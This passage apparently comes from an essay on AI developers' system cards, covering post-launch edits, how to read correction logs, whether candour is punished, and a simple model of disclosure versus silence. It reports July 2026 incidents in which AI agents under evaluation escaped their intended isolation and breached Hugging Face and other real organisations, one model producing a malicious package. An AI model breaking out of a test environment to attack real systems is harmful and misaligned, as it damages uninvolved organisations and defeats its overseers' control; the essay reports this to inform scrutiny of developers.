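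OpenAI also changes cards after publication. It did so to explain which version of o1 it had tested and to add a warning to the GPT-6 Astra card, and it reportedly reworded the GPT-6.2 card on launch day. Changes this early can be especially confusing because reviewers and journalists often work from the first copy they download. If the developer doesn't record what it changed, two people can accurately quote different versions of a card without knowing why their quotes differ.

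A developer that publishes more corrections may be recording more of its errors rather than making more. Suppose two companies each make ten errors. One finds eight and logs them, while the other finds two and corrects them silently. The first then has eight errors in its log, and the second appears to have made none. Readers should therefore consider what the errors were and who found them, as well as how many were logged.

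### The test incidents of July 2026

Errors the next summer had more serious consequences. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking evaluation that OpenAI had meant to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

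On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

These disclosures matter to readers of system cards because a test that reaches the real internet isn't the test its designers intended. A model might find answers online and score too high, or spend its time attacking the wrong target and score too low. The incidents are also direct evidence of how models behave. A model that attacks real companies when a test environment fails may do something similar when a customer misconfigures a system.

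The cards for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were already public when Anthropic disclosed the incidents. It is unconfirmed whether either company later amended its existing cards. The disclosures informed people who follow AI news, but someone who opens an old card months later to choose a model may never see them.

A system card is supposed to record what the developer knew when it released the model, so rewriting the card after an incident would make it harder for outsiders to judge the release decision later. A developer might therefore prefer to publish a separate incident report, but adding a dated note to the card would also leave the original text in place. Anthropic wouldn't need a new procedure for this, because it had already added such a note to the Opus 4.6 card to link to its sabotage report.

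For an affected hacking test, a developer could publish a note like this invented one: "On 30 July we found that 12 of the 200 runs had reached the open internet. Without them, the score is 58% instead of 61%. This changes our view of how the model behaves outside a sealed environment, but not our assessment of its hacking ability." If the developer hasn't yet worked out the effect, it can say so and link to the incident report.

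### Does candour get punished?

A detailed system card can give critics far more to write about than a missing one, so a developer might conclude that it would be better off publishing less. Simula's strongest criticism of Anthropic used a finding from Anthropic's own card. Critics could examine the weak tests, unexplained scores and debugging practices behind Opus 4.6 only because Anthropic described them. Nobody could write a comparable critique of DeepSeek V4's dangerous-capability tests, because DeepSeek had published none.

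However, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest overall grade and a B+ for sharing information. It gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing overall grades. SemiAnalysis' survey and Google's missing card both led to headlines about silence. Simula itself credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals in some respects.

Critics often object more to how a report presents a finding than to the finding itself. Simula complained that Anthropic had placed serious regressions beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic could have addressed this by putting the regressions, which it had already disclosed, in the opening summary. That might have drawn more bad press on launch day, but it would have removed the charge that Anthropic was presenting the model as better than the evidence showed.

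None of this shows whether candour costs a company money. The surveys didn't measure whether customers left a developer after reading an unfavourable result or avoided one that published nothing. The argument that candour is punished is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is mostly about which developers are criticised.

Whether silence pays depends partly on readers. Let $x$ be how bad a disclosed result looks on a scale from 0 to 10, $s$ how bad readers assume a missing result to be, and $n$ the share of readers who notice that it is missing. If the other readers don't mark the company down at all, disclosure does less damage than silence when

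$$x < n\,s.$$

Suppose a test result looks like a 4 on a scale where higher is worse. If the developer leaves it out, readers who notice the gap assume an 8 and the rest assume 0. If 30% of readers notice, the average impression is 2.4, so the developer does better by saying nothing. If 70% notice, the average is 5.6, and disclosure becomes the better choice. Surveys that list missing results increase the share of readers who notice, which makes them useful even when they can't determine whether anyone ran the tests.

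Critics can help by treating missing results as unknown when they compare companies. If one developer reports that its model sabotages 2% of tasks and another reports nothing, a table that includes only the first figure makes the company that disclosed its result look worse. Printing "not reported" beside the second company's name gives readers a reason to ask about the missing result.

A developer whose result is worse than readers would assume has a reason to withhold it. If readers assume an 8 on a scale where higher is worse, and the true result is a 9, the developer looks better by staying silent, even when everyone notices the omission. In theory, readers should then become more suspicious of silent companies, which would lead the better ones among them to disclose, and so on until only the worst remained silent. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if readers know that the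 developer has a result to disclose. Otherwise, a company with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test, and a company that expects a bad result can avoid running it.
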